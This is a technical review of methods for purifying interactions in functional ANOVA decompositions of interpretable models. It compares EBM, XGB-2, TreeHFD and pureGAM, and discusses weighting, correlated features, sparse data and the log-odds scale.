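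Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) state in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* that EBM does not purify its interactions. They compared it with two other additive models with pairwise interactions, GAMI-Lin-T and GAMI-Net. GAMI-Lin-T, their own model, uses trees with linear functions in the leaves. After training, it purifies each interaction by fitting an additive model to it and moving the fitted part to the main effects. This estimates both main effects together instead of alternating between them. GAMI-Net is a neural network that penalizes overlap between main effects and interactions but does not rule it out.

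On a million mortgage records, the three models predicted troubled loans about equally well. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen troubled loan above a sound one, was 0.856 for GAMI-Lin-T, 0.853 for EBM and 0.850 for GAMI-Net. Their graphs differed for the prediction horizon, the time between the loan's current record and the forecast date. It ranked seventh among the main effects in GAMI-Lin-T and tenth in GAMI-Net, but was not in the top ten in EBM.

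Hu and colleagues traced the difference to the interaction between the horizon and early delinquency. In EBM and GAMI-Net, this term still contained part of the horizon's main effect, so the horizon's own curve was flatter. They found that such differences were small for continuous outcomes and sometimes larger for yes-or-no ones. The comparison uses three separately trained models, so some of the gap may come from training. Even so, it is an example of how an unpurified EBM can make a variable seem less important than it is.

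Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, use purification to make ordinary boosted trees readable. They convert a trained XGBoost model into purified tables and then calculate how much each effect contributes to the predictions. They stop at trees of depth three, because tables for four or more features become too large to process easily. They argue that depth-two trees, which they call XGB-2, can beat EBM in both accuracy and interpretability. These are their average test results over ten repetitions, with the average number of interactions in each model:

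| Data | Measure | XGB-2 | EBM | Interactions, XGB-2 | Interactions, EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman (simulated) | RMSE | 0.509 | 0.603 | 44.9 | 5.2 |
| Credit approval (simulated) | AUC | 0.754 | 0.753 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Bike rentals | RMSE | 0.413 | 0.417 | 28.0 | 19.9 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | AUC | 0.774 | 0.774 | 93.3 | 48.9 |

Lower is better for RMSE (root-mean-square error), and higher is better for AUC. (The original tables label both AUC results as RMSE.) XGB-2 is clearly more accurate only on the Friedman data. On the other three data sets, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions. EBM uses fewer interactions on all four, so without further simplification it gives a reader fewer heat maps to examine.

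Yang and colleagues therefore remove minor effects after purification. The formula that generated the Friedman data has five main effects and one interaction. Pruning left XGB-2 with the same number of each and lowered its error to about 0.425. Yang and colleagues also made the curves less jagged by limiting each feature to 20 bins and requiring some effects to only rise or only fall. The AUC stayed at about 0.754 on the simulated credit data and fell from 0.774 to 0.772 on the Taiwanese data. Pruning then cut the Taiwanese model from 97 interactions to 24 with no further loss. They report pruned results only for boosted trees, so their comparison does not show whether XGB-2 would still be more accurate or easier to read than an EBM pruned the same way.

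## How the result depends on the data distribution and the outcome scale

The purified form of a model is unique only for a given weighting. Under different weights, the same predictions split differently between main effects and interactions, and a main effect can even change sign. XOR shows this with two independent features. Let F be 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they match, and let X2 equal 1 with probability q. At X1 = 0, the mean of F is q, and at X1 = 1 it is 1 − q. The main effect of X1 therefore has slope

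(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

This is +0.8 at q = 0.1, zero at q = 0.5 and −0.8 at q = 0.9. Two hospitals could use the same model and publish opposite curves for X1 because the distribution of X2 differs between their patients. The size of the interaction also depends on q. If X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the interaction accounts for all of the variance at q = 0.5 but only 36% at q = 0.1 or 0.9.

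In extreme populations, purification nearly reproduces the contradictory versions it was meant to replace. When both features are almost always 0, the slopes approach +1 and the interaction is close to zero everywhere except at (1,1), which is the AND-like version apart from scale. When both features are almost always 1, the result approaches the OR-like version, up to a constant.

The sign can flip here because X1 raises F when X2 is 0 and lowers it when X2 is 1. For two Boolean features, the slope is a weighted average of these two effects under any weighting without empty cells, even if the features are correlated. The average can change sign only if the two effects have different signs, so an analyst can check whether the direction of X1's main effect could depend on the weighting by looking at the effect of X1 at each value of X2.

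### Choosing the weighting

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* uses three weightings. The uniform one gives every cell of a table the same weight. The empirical one weights each cell by its number of training records. The Laplace weighting adds the two, so no cell has zero weight.

The paper defines each weighting only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't specify the balance between the uniform and empirical parts of the Laplace weighting. The name suggests adding one record to every cell. For a table of 64 by 64 bins and the 20,640 records of the California housing data, the uniform part would then make up 17% of the total weight. Scaling both parts to the same total before adding them would raise its share to half.

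The uniform weighting also depends on the bins. If a tree splits one bin into two without changing any prediction, that range of the feature counts twice as much as before. In the California data, cells in the Pacific count as much as cells in San Francisco, so predictions for places without houses affect the curves for latitude and longitude.

Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution of the data as the correct weighting. That rules out uniform weighting in most applications, though they use it for the genetic models. They say the true distribution is seldom known and call for better ways to estimate it. Ferrere and colleagues argue for the empirical distribution, because a trained model has never been exposed to the true one.

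These positions suit different questions. An analyst who wants to know what the model learned can use training weights. One who wants to know what it will predict for next year's patients needs weights from those patients, and one comparing two hospitals needs the same weights for both.

The paper's statements conflict on whether the choice of weighting changes any signs in the COMPAS models. The XOR example shows that a sign can change, but an auditor would need to know whether one did in these models, and for which feature. The weighting can change the shape of a feature's curve only if the feature takes part in interactions. Otherwise it can only shift the curve up or down. This fits the intensive-care models, where the weighting made little difference to GA2M's age curve but changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which has many interactions.

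### Correlated features and empty cells

When features are correlated, a main effect is no longer the average prediction at each value minus the overall average. For two features, the average at a given X1 is

E[F | X1] = f₀ + f₁(X1) + E[f₂(X2) | X1]

The last term is X2's contribution to that average. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, works out an example with six normal features, each pair of which has correlation 0.5. The function is sin(2πX1) + X1X2 + X3X4, so it does not use X5 or X6. Three common definitions of a feature's own effect give different curves:

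| Definition | X3, which the function uses | X5, which it does not use |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA | 0.4(x² − 1) | 0 |
| Average prediction among cases with the value x | 0.75(x² − 1) | 0.5(x² − 1) |
| Average prediction after setting the feature to x in every case | flat | flat |

The middle row omits a negligible sine term. Under the second definition, the unused X5 appears to matter more than X3 does under the first. The third definition gives X5 no effect, but it depends on predictions for combinations of values that may never occur. The functional ANOVA avoids both problems, but its curves are harder to explain. A purified main effect of +0.4 at a given feature value does not mean that people with that value have predictions 0.4 above average.

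The purified main effects of correlated features can overlap, and Sun and colleagues point out that a pure interaction can also overlap with the main effect of a third feature. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips, and X3 matches their XOR 90% of the time. Any two of the three features are independent, but the pure interaction of X1 and X2 has a correlation of 0.8 with X3. Hierarchical orthogonality does not prevent this, because X3 is not part of the interaction.

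Overlap between terms makes their importance harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues measure a term's importance by its variance plus its covariance with all other terms, divided by the total variance. In their model of how long people take to complete surveys, some interactions have slightly negative importance. They also state that analysts can delete minor terms without retraining because the terms are orthogonal. This contradicts their own point about overlap, because deleting a term that overlaps with others can change the best fit for the others.

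The extreme case is a pair of features that are always equal, so that only the cells (0,0) and (1,1) contain data. Ferrere and colleagues call dividing the effect between the two features an arbitrary attribution choice. The purification algorithm moves the whole effect to X1 if it starts with the rows and to X2 if it starts with the columns. InterpretML's function picks the order at random by default, so two runs on such a table could assign the effect to different features.

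Some empty cells leave the main effects unique. Suppose only (1,1) is empty. Then (1,0) is the only cell with data in its row, so the interaction must be zero there. The same argument applies to (0,1) and then to (0,0), so the interaction is zero wherever there are data, and the main effects are unique. For any table of two features, the main effects are unique if all the non-empty cells are connected by steps between non-empty cells in the same row or column. If the data fall into two blocks that share no row or column, an analyst can add a constant to X1's effect in one block and subtract it from X2's effect there without changing the prediction for any cell with data.

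The Laplace weighting makes the result unique by giving every cell some weight. But if two features are always equal, how the effect is divided between them depends on what the model predicts for combinations that never occur. The computation is also slow in this case. With 1,000 records split evenly between (0,0) and (1,1), and one added to the count in each cell, the maximal correlation is 0.996, and reducing the error a thousandfold can take about 865 passes.

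### Estimating the decomposition from a sample

Bénard objects that the purification algorithm requires a known input distribution. Analysts have only a sample, and estimating the joint distribution of many features is very difficult. The objection is weaker for models with pairwise interactions, because purifying the table for a pair requires only the joint distribution of those two features, which an analyst can estimate by counting records. Estimation is harder for deeper trees. XGBoost's default depth is six, so one leaf can depend on six features, and a table with ten bins for each would have a million cells, most of them empty.

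Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, avoids such tables by decomposing one tree at a time. The cut points of a single tree form a fairly small grid, and TreeHFD fits a value for each cell of each term by least squares. The fit minimizes both the difference between the tree's output and the sum of the terms, and the distance from zero of the sample estimates of the means that hierarchical orthogonality requires to be zero. TreeHFD then adds up the results for all trees. By default it includes terms of at most two variables, and it fills an empty cell with the value of its largest non-empty neighbour.

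Bénard proves that the estimates for a fixed set of trees converge as the sample grows, provided the joint density stays between two positive bounds. However, the terms are exactly orthogonal only within each tree. Across the whole ensemble they are approximately orthogonal, and the possible error grows as the density varies more inside the cells.

On the six-feature function above, the total squared error of TreeHFD's terms fell from 1.94 with 100 records to 0.14 with 10,000. The error of TreeSHAP, a popular method for dividing predictions among features, stayed at 1.2 or above, though its designers did not intend it to estimate this decomposition. On nine real data sets, main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced 97% to 99.9% of the variance of the XGBoost predictions. The correlations Bénard reports between interactions and their own main effects were at most 0.07 for TreeHFD, while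 the maximum for TreeSHAP ranged from 0.13 to 0.9. In the California data, the interaction of latitude and longitude accounted for 4% of the variance under TreeHFD and 16% under TreeSHAP.

Bénard's experiments do not show whether TreeHFD is more accurate than purification with empirical weights, because they left purification out of these comparisons. Bénard's reason was that the algorithm needs a known distribution, but Lengerich and colleagues had already run it with weights counted from training data, so a comparison was possible.

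In their March 2026 paper on categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues build the terms from functions that satisfy the condition by design. For two Boolean features, the interaction function is +1 where the features match and −1 where they differ, divided by the probability of the cell. Taking a weighted mean multiplies by the same probability, so the +1 and −1 in each row cancel. This is the weighted XOR again, and similar functions cover more categories and more features. Solving a linear system then gives the coefficient of each function.

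When many combinations never occur, there are more functions than the data can distinguish. The method then goes through the functions in order, main effects first, and keeps each one that is not a combination of those already kept. Ferrere and colleagues state that their formula needs no assumption about the distribution, but the cancellation fails if a cell is empty. In their example with (1,1) missing, the interaction function has weighted mean −1 instead of zero. Selecting main effects first avoids the problem there, because they already describe all three remaining cells, but the selected interactions are not guaranteed to be pure on sparse data.

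The paper's experiments measured how much of a model's output the terms reproduce. On a data set of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, main effects reproduced a classifier almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. On poker hands, where the combination of cards matters, main effects explained 0.3% of the variance. For a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, main effects explained 54%, and 10,000 functions explained 86% after 15 minutes.

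*Generalized Functional ANOVA*, posted in May 2026, extends the approach to continuous features. Ferrere and colleagues replace the plus and minus signs with polynomials that average zero and divide them by the density of the features involved. They prove that this gives a unique and stable decomposition if the features lie in a bounded box and their joint density has positive lower and upper bounds. House locations in California don't meet this condition, because the density is zero in the ocean.

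Ferrere and colleagues' estimator still needs densities, but only for single features and pairs. It fits a limited number of polynomials by least squares and works with any model that it can query. On six data sets, it reproduced 85% to 100% of the variance in the predictions of boosted trees, neural networks and additive models. It reproduced only 89% for an EBM trained on the California data. An EBM has no terms beyond pairs, so the missing 11% must come from the approximation. Purification has no such loss, because it works on the model's own tables. Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator as a proof of concept and leave analyzing its statistical error to future work.

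Sun and colleagues impose the condition during training instead. Their model, pureGAM, represents each numerical term as a smooth weighted average of trainable values, and a penalty pushes the term's estimated means towards zero. For categorical features, they construct codes from the frequencies in the data, so that the condition holds exactly whatever the coefficients are. These codes require every combination of categories to occur, and they added records to their simulated data to ensure this. The training objective includes interactions between numerical features and between categorical features, but not interactions between a numerical and a categorical feature, such as age and cancer in the pneumonia model.

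pureGAM fits all terms together, because fitting main effects first can give a worse model when features are dependent. On 23 real data sets, it had lower error than GAMI-Net on 17 and lower error than EBM on 18. It was also closer to purity than GAMI-Net on all 23. That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the measure of purity is based on the same penalty that pureGAM minimizes in training. On simulated data, where Sun and colleagues calculated purity from the true density, pureGAM was again ahead.

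Sun and colleagues give a proof of uniqueness for distributions that are "grid-closed", meaning that for any data point and any choice of some of its features, another point shares those values. This condition is too weak to guarantee uniqueness, because data in two separate blocks can meet it and still allow a constant to move between main effects. Anyone who has the training data can count the same frequencies after training, and an EBM stores them, so direct access to the data distribution does not give training the advantage over later purification that Sun and colleagues claim. All of these methods make it easier to estimate weights for a given population, but the analyst still has to choose the population.

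### The scale of the outcome

Whether an interaction exists at all can depend on how the outcome is measured. The product X1X2 is the standard example of an interaction, but its logarithm is a sum of main effects:

log(X1X2) = log(X1) + log(X2)

Lengerich and colleagues tested the purification algorithm on a blend of the two, with X1 and X2 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

Y = (1 − λ) log(X1X2) + λX1X2

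At λ = 0, the algorithm found logarithmic main effects and no interaction. As λ rose, the main effects became straighter and the interaction grew but kept the same pattern. The linearity of purification predicts this, because the logarithms contribute nothing to the interaction, so it must be λ times the pure interaction of the product, which is (X1 − 0.5)(X2 − 0.5). This agreement confirms that the algorithm works as intended.

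How much of the product X1X2 is interaction depends on the feature distribution as well as the outcome scale. For these uniform features, the pure interaction accounts for one seventh of the product's variance, and main effects account for the rest. For independent standard normal features, the pure interaction accounts for all of the variance.

Scale matters most for models of yes-or-no outcomes, because GA2Ms and boosted trees usually add their terms in log odds. In such a model, features that don't interact multiply the odds independently of each other. Suppose a patient's baseline risk of death is 2%, and each of two conditions multiplies the odds by five. Either condition alone raises the risk to 9.3%, and both together raise it to 33.8%. If the increases in risk added up, the total would be 16.5%. The interaction heat map would be blank, even though the risk with both conditions is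 17 percentage points higher than that total. If the risk with both were instead 16.5%, the model would need a negative interaction, with a product coefficient of −0.95 in log odds.

The main effects and the intercept are also averages of log odds. If half of the patients have a 1% risk of death and half have a 50% risk, the average risk is 25.5%, but the average log odds correspond to a risk of 9.1%. A reader who converts the purified intercept into a probability would therefore greatly underestimate how many patients die.

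Methods that use different scales can therefore give different results for the same classifier. Bénard decomposes the log odds of boosted trees, while Ferrere and colleagues decompose predicted probabilities, so their finding that main effects suffice for the mushroom data applies to probabilities. An analyst cannot switch scales by converting each purified table separately, because the conversion applies to the sum of all the terms. To find out whether two conditions interact on the risk scale, the analyst has to convert whole predictions and compare the risks for patients with neither condition, only one, or both.
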